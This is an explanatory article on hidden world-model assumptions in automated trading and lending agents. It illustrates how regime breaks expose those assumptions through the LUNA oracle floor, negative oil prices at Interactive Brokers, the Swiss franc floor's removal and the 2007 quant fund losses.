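# Hidden assumptions about the world in automated agents, and how regime breaks expose them

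## What a hidden assumption is and why stable conditions conceal it

An automated agent is a system that observes its surroundings and acts on them without a person approving each step. This includes fixed trading programs and language-model agents, whose decisions come from a large language model that can call tools. Every agent works only while certain facts about the world remain true. Developers write down some of these facts and have the agent check a few, and the rest are hidden assumptions. These cause no trouble while conditions are stable, so developers often discover them only when conditions change abruptly and an agent does damage while working as designed.

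A hypothetical program lends dollars against deposits of a digital token. A borrower deposits tokens worth $100 and receives $60. Once a minute, the program reads the token's price from an outside data feed. If the deposit's value falls to $75 (making the loan 80% of it), the program sells the tokens to recover the $60. The price can fall by another fifth between the decision and the sale before the lender takes a loss, because the sale would still bring in $60.

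This works only if several things are true outside the program. The feed has to report the price at which people are actually trading, even on bad days. The price must not drop by more than a fifth in the time a sale takes. Somebody has to be willing to buy, and the lender's own sales must be small enough not to push the price down before they go through. If the token's value depends on a promise, such as an issuer's promise to redeem each one for a dollar, the issuer has to keep it. None of these conditions appear in the code, which contains only a price, a threshold and an order to sell.

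An agent's world model is whatever in it determines what it expects to be true now and to happen next. The lender's world model is a handful of rules, while a learned agent's is in the numbers that training produced, where nobody can simply read it. An assumption is a statement about the world that must hold for the agent to do what its developers want, and it is hidden if nobody wrote it down and nothing checks it. A developer may know that an assumption can fail and still leave it hidden. Everyone who trades tokens, for example, knows that buyers can disappear. With language-model agents, the assumption may come from the route an agent happened to take rather than from the task. *When Successful Strategies Fail* (2026) therefore tests agents by invalidating what a successful run relied on while keeping the task solvable.

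### Facts, specification and requirement

The software researchers Michael Jackson and Pamela Zave worked out a precise way to say what is missing. By Zave's own account the work began with a 1992 paper on describing the world around a program and matured into "Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering" in 1997. They keep apart two things that programmers easily run together. A requirement states what people want in the world: every loan ends in repayment or in a sale that covers it. A specification states how the machine should behave at its boundary with the world: when the reported value falls to $75, send a sell order. The lender's program has no direct hold on repayment. It can only read a feed and send orders, so facts about the world have to carry the argument the rest of the way. In symbols,

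W, S ⊨ R

where W is the set of facts about the world, S the specification, R the requirement, and "⊨" means that R is true in every situation in which everything on the left is true. A hidden assumption is a statement that the argument needs and that is missing from W. Without it there is at least one possible situation in which every listed fact holds, the program meets its specification to the letter, and the lender still loses money.

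*From Worlds to Machines*, van Lamsweerde's account of Jackson's work, works through one such argument for a car whose handbrake releases automatically. The brake must release when the engine speed rises. The controller can only read a sensor variable and set a control variable, so its specification says that if the sensor variable is "up", the controller sets the control variable to "off". Two facts connect this specification to the requirement. The sensor variable is "up" exactly when the engine speed is rising, and the control variable is "off" exactly when the brake is physically released. Replacing the variables in the specification with these physical events gives the requirement.

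But rising engine speed was itself a stand-in for the driver's wish to set off. Inferring that wish from engine speed assumes that the engine speeds up only when the driver presses the accelerator, and air conditioning speeds it up too. On a hot day, the car could release the handbrake when the driver didn't want to move, even though every line of the controller was correct.

Van Lamsweerde divides the statements in W by how reliable they are. Natural laws always hold. Other descriptions usually hold, such as "handbrakes are never used below temperatures of –50°". Expectations about people, such as that a driver will press the pedal to start, concern behaviour that the machine cannot enforce. The division is sound, but developers can misclassify a statement. Van Lamsweerde suggests that an implicit belief may have caused a serious incident when an Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw in the rain.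 The belief was that an aircraft's wheels turn if and only if it is moving along the runway, which looks like a natural law but is false when the aircraft aquaplanes.

Mathematical proof does not close the gap either. In *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026) apply the same relation to AI agents that must prove each action complies with an agreement before taking it. They stress that a proof relates a system to a model of it and never relates the model to the world. In one example, an agent manages a small portfolio. Its record of a quote is valid if the data service reported that price at that time, "whatever the price is now". The agent's proofs are about such records. Whether the investor's money is safe depends on two further conditions, both statements about W, which Ciliberto and colleagues call fidelity and adequacy. Fidelity requires that the records remain a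 valid description of the world. Adequacy requires that compliance in the records be enough to secure what the investor wanted.

### Five kinds of assumption

The lender's assumptions fall into five kinds, which recur wherever an agent trades, lends or otherwise acts among other parties.

| Kind | What the lender assumes | What would make it false |
|---|---|---|
| Range of a quantity | The price falls by less than a fifth while a sale goes through | A collapse within a minute (for an oil-trading program, a price below zero, as in 2020) |
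| Permanence of a rule or policy | The issuer redeems each token for a dollar | The issuer suspends redemption |
| Behaviour of others | Buyers keep bidding as the price falls | Many buyers withdraw at once |
| The agent's own effect on its surroundings | Its sales leave the price roughly where it was | Its holdings outgrow what the market can absorb |
| Reliability of inputs and tools | The feed reports the current market price | The feed stops, lags or reports a wrong number |

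One failure can involve several kinds, as happened to a real lender of this type on 12 May 2022. Venus Protocol, which lends cryptocurrency against deposits, accepted the token LUNA and took its price from a feed run by Chainlink. As LUNA collapsed, the feed reached a built-in floor at about 09:20 UTC and stopped at $0.107, while the market price fell to about $0.01. Anyone could then buy LUNA for about a cent, deposit it, and borrow against it as if it were worth nearly eleven cents. The Venus team noticed the difference four hours later and paused the system at about 15:15, by which time the shortfall was about $14.2 million.

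The Record's *Collapse of Luna cryptocurrency leads to $11 million exploit on Venus Protocol* reports that Chainlink described the price floor as a circuit breaker against flash crashes and market manipulation. Such a floor helps when a price below it is a temporary distortion, but does harm when the asset's price has really fallen that far. Venus therefore depended on a price input that was reliable only within a certain range.

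### Why a clean record cannot reveal the assumption

A regime is a period in which the process that produces an agent's observations stays roughly the same. A regime break is an abrupt change in that process, after which relations that the agent learned or its developers coded no longer hold. Economists use the idea because markets often change their behaviour abruptly and the new behaviour then often persists for many periods, as Ang and Timmermann (2011) observe in *Regime Changes and Financial Markets*. For example, the average return on stocks, the size of their swings and how closely they moved together all changed dramatically at the start of the 2008–2009 financial crisis and stayed changed throughout it.

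Suppose the lending program has two versions, one with no provision for a feed that stops and another that compares two feeds and pauses if they disagree. As long as both feeds work, the two versions make the same loans and the same sales. A test that replays the market's history through both will find no difference, however long the history is, because it contains no feed failure.

The same holds for beliefs about the world. Let A be the belief that the token's price can never fall by a fifth in a minute, and B the belief that it cannot do so under present conditions but can under others. By Bayes' rule, the odds of A against B after seeing data D are

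P(A | D) / P(B | D) = [P(D | A) / P(D | B)] × [P(A) / P(B)]

If all the data come from present conditions, A and B give them the same probability. The first factor on the right is then 1, so the odds stay the same however much of this data is collected. Econometricians face the same problem when they test how many regimes a series contains. Ang and Timmermann explain that standard tests break down because, if there is only one regime, the data do not determine the properties of a second. Researchers often set the number at two instead of testing for it.

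*EvoBelief* (2026) tests learned agents on a very small regime break. An agent in a two-room grid has to get through a locked door and has three keys to choose from. The blue key opens the door in the first twenty episodes and the green key opens it in the next twenty, with no signal that the key has changed. After episode 20, the agent's experience fits "the blue key opens the door" and "the blue key opens the door for now" equally well. The *EvoBelief* agent drops the rule once attempts start to fail, experiments again, and solves most episodes both before and after the switch. Agents with a frozen world model rarely solved tasks in the two main families, but those tasks also had hidden preconditions, so the switch alone may not explain the result.

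Favourable conditions can also make a fragile policy look adequate. In *Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* (2026), language-model agents allocated a simulated company's resources over 132 months. Conditions turned from favourable to adverse around months 40 to 60, when most of the failures occurred. The human used for comparison had started building up cash in the first 20 months, accumulated more than $150 million, and survived the downturn. Most of the agents, which were models from early 2026 or before, still held about the $15 million they began with. For more than three years, nothing in the simulation had penalised them enough to end the run.

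### What 37 clean years show

Statisticians can say something more definite if a violation has the same small chance of happening every day. The tool is the "rule of three", which Eypasch (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended to surgeons who were reporting new keyhole operations with no serious complications. If each of n independent trials has a probability p of going wrong, the probability that none does is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that one cannot rule out at 95% confidence is the one that makes this probability 5%:

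(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, which gives p ≈ 3/n. In the published series that Eypasch examined, no patient had lost a limb or died from a major injury to a blood vessel. Depending on the size of the series, the results were still compatible with rates from 0.4% to 12% of operations.

For example, a market assumption that has held on every trading day for 37 years has held for 9,250 days, at 250 trading days a year. The bound on its violation rate is 3/9,250, or about 0.00032 per day. That is one violation in roughly 3,080 trading days, or a little over twelve years. If the true rate were at that bound, the chance of at least one violation in the next five years would be about one in three. Lowering the bound to one violation a century would take 300 years without a violation.

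Even that estimate is too optimistic, because it treats the 9,250 days as independent draws from one unchanging process, while days within a regime resemble each other. If violations can occur only in certain regimes and the whole record comes from a single regime, the number of independent trials is closer to 1 than to 9,250. With n = 1, the exact formula gives p = 0.95, so one regime without violations is compatible with violations in 95% of all regimes. Five regimes without violations would lower that figure only to about 45%.

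Engineers who certify safety-critical software face the same problem. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, studied a protection system for a nuclear power plant and found that assuming independent tests can make an assessment "extremely optimistic", because software with an unacceptably high failure rate may still be very likely to pass a long series of tests. Their *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) found that in some scenarios a record with no failures justifies less confidence than a record with a few. A possible explanation is that scattered failures are a sign that the tests varied, whereas an unbroken run of successes may come from repeating what is effectively the same test.

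### Breaks, noise, drift and bugs

Not every surprise is a regime break, and the remedies differ. The standard model that Ang and Timmermann set out helps to keep the cases apart:

yₜ = μ(sₜ) + φ(sₜ) · yₜ₋₁ + σ(sₜ) · εₜ

Here yₜ is today's value of some quantity, such as the return on a token, and sₜ is the current regime. The regime sets the average level (μ), how strongly yesterday's value carries over (φ), and the typical size of shocks (σ). The shock εₜ is random.

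Noise is movement in εₜ while the regime stays the same. If the token's daily returns are normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 3%, the token will fall 4% or more about one day in eleven, and the lender should do nothing special in response. A larger jump that reverses at once is not a lasting break either, although it can ruin an agent that sells before the reversal.

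In a regime break sₜ changes, and the averages, links and shock sizes change with it. From 1979 to 1982 the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, based its policy on the quantity of money, and interest rates behaved markedly differently. A trading rule fitted to earlier years would no longer have described how they moved. *Macroeconomic Regimes and Regime Shifts* (Hamilton, 2016) associates breaks in economic data with recessions, financial panics and currency crises. Some regimes recur, as recessions do, and an agent with a long enough history can learn from the previous one. Others are new, so no history contains an example of them. Ang and Timmermann suggest that irreversible changes in law or technology are of this kind.

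Slow drift changes the same properties in small steps. Suppose that trading in the lender's token shrinks by 2% a month. No single month looks unusual, yet volume halves in just under three years, and sales that once barely affected the price begin to move it. Drift can end in the same loss as a break, but it leaves a trend in the data that somebody could have monitored.

In Jackson and Zave's relation, a plain bug is a different kind of failure, in which the program does not do what S demands even though the facts in W may all be true. On 1 August 2012, while processing 212 small customer orders, the order-routing system of the broker Knight Capital sent millions of orders into the market in 45 minutes, according to the *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* of the SEC, the US securities regulator. The SEC put the eventual loss at more than $460 million and pointed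 to a failed deployment of code. The same failure would have harmed the firm on an ordinary trading day.

A bug and a hidden assumption can look much the same from outside. In early 2026 the crypto lender Moonwell lost $1.78 million because its program had a badly wrong price for a token, as Venus's had. The OECD's *AI-Generated Code Error Causes $1.78M Loss in DeFi Protocol Moonwell* (2026) attributes the loss to faulty price code that an AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, had co-written. A test that replayed an ordinary week of prices through both lenders' programs could have exposed Moonwell's error, but Venus's program would have passed.

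## Assumptions about prices and policies: oil below zero in 2020 and the Swiss franc in 2015

The main US oil futures contract traded below zero for the first time on 20 April 2020, 37 years after its launch. Hundreds of customers of the online broker Interactive Brokers could neither see the negative price nor sell at it. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US regulator of futures markets, later published an order describing which parts of the broker's software had failed. The order makes it unusually easy to trace how one false assumption about prices led to more than $82 million of losses. Five years earlier, traders in the Swiss franc market had relied on a different kind of price limit, which existed only because a central bank maintained it.

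### How a barrel of oil came to have a negative price

A futures contract is an agreement to buy or sell something at a set price on a later date. The contract for West Texas Intermediate (WTI) crude oil covers 1,000 barrels, delivered at Cushing, Oklahoma, and trades on NYMEX, an exchange owned by CME Group. Anyone who has bought a contract and still holds it when trading ends must take the oil. Most financial traders have nowhere to put it, so they sell their contracts before then.

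The assumption that prices cannot fall below zero holds for things that people can keep or abandon at no cost, such as a worthless share. But an expiring oil contract obliges its holder to take delivery of the oil, so a holder with nowhere to store it may pay somebody to take over the contract.

By April 2020 the pandemic had cut demand for oil, and the storage tanks at Cushing were filling up. According to the CFTC's *Interim Staff Report* (2020), the contract for May delivery closed at $18.27 a barrel on Friday 17 April. On Monday it fell below zero at about 2:08 p.m. New York time and reached –$40.32 at 2:29. Its settlement price, the official price for the day, was –$37.63. By about eight that evening it was above zero again, and it expired the next day at $10.01. Contracts for all later months settled above zero throughout.

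The staff report listed conditions that coincided with the crash, such as scarce storage and an unusually large number of open contracts, but it did not identify a root cause. Berkovitz (2020), a CFTC commissioner, called the report "incomplete and inadequate" the day it came out, in *Statement of Commissioner Dan M. Berkovitz Regarding the CFTC Staff Report*. Berkovitz argued that the same supply and demand had existed on Tuesday, when the contract settled at $10.01. The tanks at Cushing held about 60 million barrels against a working capacity of about 76 million, and deliveries caused no unusual trading on the last day. Berkovitz wanted the staff to analyse the final twenty minutes and the heavy use of "trade at settlement" orders, in which traders agree to deal at or near the day's settlement price before it is known.

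A later model offers a mechanism that could explain the difference between Monday and Tuesday. Zimbidis and Sircar (2026), in *Negative Oil & Nickel Squeeze*, divide traders into those who can take delivery and those who cannot. If the second group has bought more contracts than it has sold, it must sell the excess to the first group before expiry. The observed price is then a mixture:

F_obs = (1 − ε) · F_lic + ε · H

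Here F_lic is what the price would be if everyone could take delivery, H is the price at which the forced sellers find buyers, and ε is the excess of forced sellers as a share of all open contracts. The observed price can be negative while F_lic stays positive. If F_lic was $13.14, ε must be about 0.87 for the model to reproduce the settlement price.

That imbalance is very large, and the $13.14 is an assumption. Zimbidis and Sircar acknowledge that the published totals cannot show who held the contracts. Open contracts fell from 108,593 to 13,044 during the day as holders rushed to get out. At least one seller, the Bank of China, is known to have been forced to sell. It had sold an oil-linked product to retail investors, covered itself by buying these futures, and had to sell them that Monday.

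The disputed cause determines which data could give a warning next time. A program can track how much oil is in the tanks, because the government publishes the figure every week. But if forced selling drove the price, the most useful information was who held the contracts and who could take delivery, which outsiders could not see.

### What failed at Interactive Brokers

Interactive Brokers did not let customers hold the NYMEX contract close to expiry. The CFTC's *In the Matter of Interactive Brokers LLC* (2021) concerns two related contracts, a smaller "E-mini" version on NYMEX and a WTI contract on ICE Futures Europe. Both settle in cash at the main contract's settlement price, so customers were exposed to –$37.63 a barrel even though they would never have had to take delivery of oil.

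The trouble began in the price feed, which supplied both the customers' screens and the broker's internal systems. The feed rejected negative prices for these contracts as errors. Such a filter is useful when a negative price is a mistake, much as the floor in Venus's token feed was useful against flash crashes, but from 2:08 p.m. it was discarding correct prices.

Customers therefore did not see that the price was negative. They could not place limit orders (orders that set the worst price a trader will accept) below zero. Once the market had crossed zero, they also could not enter orders to sell what they held.

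The credit system used the same feed to value each account. When an account no longer has enough money to support its positions, the system generally sells them automatically. Without the negative prices, it overstated the value of accounts that had bought oil contracts and did not try to sell positions it would normally have sold. If it valued a 1,000-barrel contract at zero, for example, it overstated the account by $37,630 at settlement. The feed was built to pass on only plausible prices, but the credit system needed every price, and nothing in the software handled this mismatch.

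Staff discovered another flaw when they went through the day's trade records. A customer who opens a position has to have a minimum sum available, called the initial margin. The broker's own requirement for the ICE contract that day was $8,462.50, but the program capped it at the full value of the contract:

margin = min($8,462.50, 1,000 × price)

The cap looks reasonable if a buyer can never lose more than the purchase price, which again is true only if the price cannot fall below zero. It took effect when oil dropped below $8.46 a barrel. At $2.50, the program required $2,500 per contract, so a customer with $100,000 could buy 40 contracts instead of the 11 possible without the cap. Each contract lost $40,130 by settlement, about sixteen times the margin. The customer would have lost about $1.6 million on 40 contracts, compared with about $440,000 on 11.

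Even the full margin would have covered only about a fifth of that fall, so the danger would have existed without the cap, but the cap made it much greater. The CFTC found that customers could open more than three times as many contracts as the usual requirement would have allowed.

Interactive Brokers estimated customers' losses at more than $82.57 million. It compensated 272 customers, about $300,000 each on average, for the difference between a settlement at zero and one at –$37.63. The CFTC counted these payments as the restitution it ordered and added a $1.75 million penalty, reduced because the firm cooperated and repaired its systems. The firm settled without admitting or denying the findings.

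### The warnings before 20 April

Interactive Brokers knew that the oil price might go negative, as the exchange had been saying for more than two weeks. On 3 April, CME Group's *Changes to Price and Strike Price Eligibility Flags for Certain Energy Products* (2020) announced to trading firms that the exchange's data would mark oil contracts as eligible for negative prices. For the time being, the exchange would still reject orders at such prices with the message "Price must be greater than zero". The exchange had therefore written down the assumption that prices were positive, and a program checked orders against it.

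A plan for option prices followed on 8 April. On 15 April, CME Clearing's *Testing opportunities in CME's "New Release" environment for negative prices and strikes* (2020) invited firms to start trying negative prices immediately in a test version of the exchange. Its list of affected products included the E-mini contract that Interactive Brokers' customers held. It also noted that some existing contracts on the difference between two oil prices had long traded below zero. On 20 April, before the price crossed zero, the exchange told its members that oil contracts could trade at negative prices, with no lower limit.

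Interactive Brokers had begun changing its code and was testing the changes, but had not deployed them. In the firm's defence, none of the early notices included a date, and according to the first, the exchange did not yet support trading at negative prices. The CFTC still found that the firm had failed to supervise its systems diligently. By 22 April, two days after the crash, the firm had fixed enough for customers to see negative prices and enter orders. That suggests the remaining work was fairly small and that the firm had not treated it as urgent enough.

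A developer who knew the assumption could also miss some of the places where the software depended on it. Someone who read the notices and searched for code that handles prices would have found the feed, the order screen and the account valuation. The margin cap depended on the same assumption but was harder to find, because it caused damage while the price was still positive.

The exchange's plan for options was much more definite. CME Clearing (2020) described it as "a tested plan" for prices that kept falling towards zero. The formula that the exchange used to value options and set margins on them could not handle a negative oil price, so the plan was to switch to another. The exchange might switch if WTI futures for any month settled between $8 and $11. It would switch if they settled below $8, starting on the next trading day. Firms would get one day's notice. Gasoline and heating oil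 had similar triggers, at 20 and 30 cents a gallon.

But the trigger used only one price a day, so it could give an early warning only if the market settled near the threshold at least once on its way down. The May contract settled at $18.27 on Friday and at –$37.63 on Monday, passing through the whole range from $11 to $8 in one session. CME Clearing's *Switch to Bachelier Options Pricing Model* (2020) announced the change on 21 April, to take effect at the end of trading on the 22nd. The delay probably did little harm, since all later months had settled above zero on the Monday. A trigger based on prices during the day would have fired earlier, but it could also have switched models because of a brief dip.

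### Where the option formula breaks

A call option is the right, without the obligation, to buy something at a fixed price, called the strike, on a later date. Choi, Kwak and colleagues (2021), in *A Black–Scholes user's guide to the Bachelier model*, compare the two formulas at issue. In both, F is today's futures price, K the strike and T the time until the option expires. N is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a given value, and n is the height of the normal curve there. Before any discounting for interest, the value of a call under the first formula, known as Black-76, is

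C = F · N(d₁) − K · N(d₂), where d₁ = ln(F/K) / (σ√T) + σ√T/2 and d₂ = d₁ − σ√T

Under the Bachelier formula, named after the French mathematician who published it in 1900, the value is

C = (F − K) · N(d) + s√T · n(d), where d = (F − K) / (s√T)

The volatility σ in Black-76 measures percentage moves, while s in Bachelier measures moves in dollars. Only Bachelier therefore allows negative prices, because a price can keep halving without reaching zero, but a large enough drop in dollars takes it below zero.

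Suppose the futures price is –$10, the strike is $5, and the typical size of the price change before expiry (s√T) is $15. Black-76 requires the logarithm of –10/5, or –2, which does not exist among the real numbers. Depending on the programming language, the program stops with an error or produces a "not a number" value that spoils every total it enters. At a price of exactly zero the logarithm is not finite either. Bachelier has no such difficulty:

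d = (−10 − 5) / 15 = −1

C = −15 × 0.1587 + 15 × 0.2420 ≈ $1.25

The option is worth something because there is still about a 16% chance that oil will end above $5.

Black-76 can also return a wrong price without causing a mathematical error. An option with a strike of –$5 gives its holder the right to be paid $5 a barrel for taking oil. If the futures price is again –$10, then F/K is +2, and the logarithm exists. With σ√T set at 0.5, Black-76 returns a value of –$5.13, but an option can't be worth less than zero, because its holder can decline to exercise it. Bachelier gives $3.81. A program that checks only for mathematical errors would accept the Black-76 value. CME Clearing's plan ruled this case out by listing no negative strikes until it had changed models.

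At ordinary prices the two formulas give nearly the same values. Take a three-month option with F and K both at $60 and a volatility of 40% a year, which corresponds to $24 a year in Bachelier's terms. Black-76 gives a value of $4.78 and Bachelier gives $4.79. A developer who compared them only on options like this one would have no reason to prefer either, although Black-76 rests on the assumption that the price of oil can never be negative. Choi and colleagues note that negative interest rates after the 2008 financial crisis had already forced bond traders to reconsider their option models.

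The Bachelier model assumes instead that the typical move in dollars is the same whatever the price. It also assigns the same volatility to every strike, which is not how traders priced options in 2020. *The additive Bachelier model with an application to the oil option market* (Baviera and Massaria, 2025) adds two parameters, for the asymmetry and curvature of volatility across strikes, to describe the oil options traded while the exchange used the formula. CME Clearing returned to the earlier models on 31 August (*Transition Back to Whaley and Black 76 Options Pricing Methodology*, 2020). This was reasonable if oil was again far from zero, but it restored the old assumption, so the exchange still had to keep its plan for abandoning that assumption ready.

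### A floor that a central bank maintained

The exchange rate between the franc and the euro is usually quoted in francs per euro, so a lower number means a stronger franc. From 2011, the Swiss National Bank bought foreign currency when necessary to keep the rate from falling below 1.20, because an overvalued franc would hurt exporters and the wider economy. A trading program could treat 1.20 as the lowest possible price, but only the bank's willingness to keep buying guaranteed that limit.

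On 18 December 2014, the bank reaffirmed the minimum rate and introduced an interest rate of –0.25% on large deposits that banks held with it (release reposted by Mondo Visione). Four weeks later, on 15 January 2015, its chairman, Thomas Jordan, announced that the minimum rate would end "with immediate effect" and that the deposit rate would fall to –0.75%. In *The rationale for discontinuing the minimum exchange rate and lowering interest rates*, Jordan (2015) called the minimum rate an "exceptional and temporary measure". He explained that the euro had fallen considerably against the dollar and taken the franc down with it, so holding the franc down against the euro was no longer justified.

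The announcement came at 9:30 a.m. London time. For some time afterward, there was no single market price that a program could have read. Golovtchenko (2015), in *EUR/CHF Nosedives as SNB Abandons Floor, Freezing Trading Platforms*, found brokers' platforms showing anything from 1.02 to 1.17 francs per euro at 9:53. Trading in options on the franc practically stopped, according to *Gauging market dynamics using trade repository data*, a Bank of England study. Reports also differ on how far the rate fell. Delivorias (2015), in *The Swiss decision to discontinue the exchange rate ceiling*, gives a low of 0.97 that day. *Currency manager calls for Swiss franc liquidity inquest* reports that the franc rose 40% against the euro within half an hour, which would mean about 0.86, before losing most of the gain.

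Programs that estimate risk from recent price movements were especially vulnerable. Suppose one had measured typical daily moves of 0.1% while the rate stayed just above the floor. A fall from 1.20 to 0.97 is 19%, or about 190 times as large. The estimate could have been accurate while the central bank was buying and still have contained no information about how the market would behave once it stopped.

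### How algorithms traded after the floor went

Most evidence on how automated traders behave in a regime break is anecdotal, but the evidence for the franc is better. *Judgement Day* (Breedon, Chen and colleagues, 2018), a Bank of England working paper, used data from EBS, a large electronic currency-trading platform. The data covered three weeks centred on 15 January and recorded quotes and trades at intervals of a tenth of a second. They also showed whether each order came through a manual or an algorithmic interface, and whether a bank or a professional trading firm, such as a hedge fund, ran the algorithm. Algorithms accounted for about 60% of euro–franc trading.

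In a summary of the work, Breedon, Chen and colleagues describe two main tests. One concerned liquidity, the ease of trading without moving the price. Traders provide liquidity by leaving orders in the market for others to accept, and consume it by demanding immediate trades. Counting the two kinds of order shows who was helping others to trade and who was adding to the pressure. On the day of the announcement, the algorithms of professional trading firms consumed more liquidity than they provided, while people trading manually did the opposite. This held after the researchers subtracted the central bank's estimated trading from the manual total. The gap between buying and selling prices also widened more where algorithms were still providing liquidity.

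FinanceFeeds' *Viewpoint on BoE's SNB event study* reports that in the twenty minutes after the announcement, people accounted for 50% of the trades that provided liquidity but only 19% of those that consumed it.

In the other test, the researchers separated price changes that reflected new information from those that did not, and estimated how much each type of trader had contributed. The professional firms' algorithms had previously contributed almost a third of the informative changes. On 15 January that share fell close to zero, although their share of trading recovered after several minutes. Banks' algorithms added materially to the uninformative changes, often by buying francs as the franc rose. Breedon and colleagues suspect that some of these algorithms were automatically hedging options, but describe this as speculation.

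The trading that normally corrects inconsistent exchange rates also stopped working. When the rates between euros, francs and dollars are inconsistent, a trader can profit by converting money through all three and back. These opportunities became 100 times more frequent and 20 times larger on average. Before the announcement, trading had increased whenever they appeared, most of all among the professional firms' algorithms, but on the day itself it did not. The researchers found no significant change in liquidity for currency pairs that did not include the franc.

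The published version, *Judgment day* (Breedon, Chen and colleagues, 2023), is more cautious. It says that algorithmic trading "appears to have contributed" to the deterioration, and it gives more weight to the central bank, which stepped aside at first and then helped to calm the market, more through the signals it sent than through the amounts it traded. Human traders could interpret those signals most easily, which may explain why their trading was stabilising. They may have done better because they could work out what the central bank now wanted, information that the algorithms probably had no way to use.

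The study cannot show whether any program contained the number 1.20. The data identify the interface an order came through, but not the rule behind the order or whether somebody had switched a program off. An algorithm that withdrew because it had reached its risk limit was arguably doing what its developers wanted. The evidence does indicate that many programs responded in similar ways. Breedon and colleagues conclude that markets benefit from participants with different strategies, and they caution against generalising from a single event.

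### Announced and denied breaks

The two cases called for different precautions. The oil exchange could warn everybody, because preparing for negative prices did not make them more likely. A broker that updated its feed on 10 April lost nothing if oil stayed at $18. After the crash, the CFTC gave a similar warning about other contracts, as MLex's *US CFTC warns industry to prepare for possibly extreme market volatility* (2020) reported that May. Firms that received such notices had to find all the affected code and change it in time.

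The Swiss National Bank could hardly have done the same. If it had announced in December that the floor would end in January, traders would have rushed to sell it euros at 1.20, hoping to buy them back for less a few weeks later. The bank would have had to buy an enormous amount of euros or abandon the floor at once. A central bank will therefore reaffirm such a floor whether it intends to keep it or is about to drop it. Like a clean record from a single regime, the December release fitted both possibilities about equally well, so a program or developer that treated it as new evidence for the floor was mistaken.

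Anyone could see that the euro was falling against the dollar and that European and American monetary policy were moving apart, and Jordan cited both in January as reasons for the bank's decision. A careful observer could have inferred that the floor was becoming harder to justify, but not when the bank would end it. A developer whose agent depended on the floor could not count on having time to change the code, and had to decide in advance how large a position the agent could hold if the rate might fall by a fifth before the agent could sell.

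## Assumptions about other traders and one's own effect on the market

A fund may assume that it can sell everything it holds within a day at close to the current price. Suppose ten funds each hold $100 million of the same shares, and buyers will take $150 million a day before the price drops much. Any one fund could sell its whole holding in a day without moving the price much. If all ten sell on the same day, they offer $1 billion to buyers who want $150 million, and the assumption fails for all of them. This assumption can fail just because many agents do the same thing at once, unlike those that failed only when the oil price fell below zero or the Swiss central bank changed its policy.

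To detect this problem in advance, developers need a simulated market in which other agents trade and prices react. Replaying past prices through an agent will not expose it, because recorded prices do not respond to the agent's orders and the test runs only one copy of the agent.

### The quant losses of August 2007

In the week of 6 August 2007, some of the most consistently profitable hedge funds in the US stock market suffered record losses. These "quant" funds used computer models to choose their shares. Most were market-neutral, meaning they bought some shares and sold an equal value of others short (borrowing shares to sell in the hope of buying them back at a lower price). Gains and losses from a move in the whole market should have cancelled out. The following week, the press reported that the funds had lost between 5% and 30% for the month. David Viniar, the chief financial officer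 of Goldman Sachs, spoke of "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row".

Hedge funds keep their positions secret, so outsiders could not simply look up what had happened. Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, simulated a simple strategy of the same general type and used it as a measuring instrument. Each day it buys the shares that did worse than average the day before and sells short those that did better. The weight of share i on day t is

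ωᵢ,ₜ = −(1/N) · (Rᵢ,ₜ₋₁ − Rₘ,ₜ₋₁)

where N is the number of shares, Rᵢ,ₜ₋₁ is the share's return on the previous day, and Rₘ,ₜ₋₁ is the average return of all the shares that day. A positive weight means buying and a negative weight means selling short.

Suppose there are only three shares, and yesterday they returned +4%, +1% and −2%. The average was 1%, so the weights are −1%, 0 and +1%. The strategy sells the first share short, ignores the second, and buys an equal dollar amount of the third. With $100 million on each side, it makes $2 million if the first share falls by 1% and the third rises by 1%. It loses $2 million if each moves 1% further in yesterday's direction.

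The strategy therefore profits when prices bounce back. Part of that profit is payment for providing liquidity, because the strategy buys when somebody who needs to sell in a hurry pushes a price down. It loses money when the selling continues for days, which is why Khandani and Lo could use it to detect a large liquidation.

This kind of trading had become much less profitable. Before trading costs, the simulated strategy's average return fell from 1.38% a day in 1995 to 0.15% in 2006, while money flowed into funds that traded in similar ways. Managers could maintain their returns by borrowing more. Leverage here means the total value of a fund's long and short positions divided by its own capital. A fund with $100 million long, $100 million short and $100 million of capital has leverage of 2:1, the level used to calculate the simulated returns. Khandani and Lo calculated that a fund would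 have needed almost 8:1 in 2006 to match the strategy's average return in 1998. At 8:1, the same positions are backed by only $25 million, so every gain or loss is four times as large a share of the fund's capital.

| Day in August 2007 | Simulated return | In daily standard deviations of 2006 (0.52%) | Return at 8:1 | What $100 invested before Tuesday becomes at 8:1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 7 | −1.16% | −2.2 | −4.64% | $95.36 |
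| Wednesday 8 | −2.83% | −5.4 | −11.33% | $84.56 |
| Thursday 9 | −2.86% | −5.5 | −11.43% | $74.89 |
| Friday 10 | +5.92% | +11.4 | +23.67% | $92.62 |

The three losses total 6.85% without the extra leverage. If daily returns were independent and varied as much as they had in 2006, the standard deviation over three days would be 0.52% × √3, or about 0.90%, so the loss was 7.6 standard deviations. Under a normal distribution, a loss that large would occur about once in 800 billion years, so the assumed distribution is much more likely to have been wrong. Khandani and Lo call it "disingenuous" to describe a strategy as successful except during such events.

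At 8:1 leverage, the fund lost about a quarter of its capital in three days. It recovered most of that on Friday, but only if it had not closed its positions on Thursday evening. Without extra leverage, the strategy lost 0.43% over the full week, which was not unusual. An agent that checked its results weekly would hardly have noticed, but a lender who checked the fund's accounts daily could have cut off its credit before the recovery.

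### The unwind hypothesis

Khandani and Lo propose that somebody quickly closed one or more large market-neutral portfolios on 7 and 8 August. A firm that had lost money on American mortgages may have needed cash, and shares were easy to sell. Closing such a portfolio means selling the shares it owns and buying back those it has sold short. The selling pushes down the price of the shares it owned, and the buying pushes up the price of those it had shorted, so every other fund with similar positions loses on both sides.

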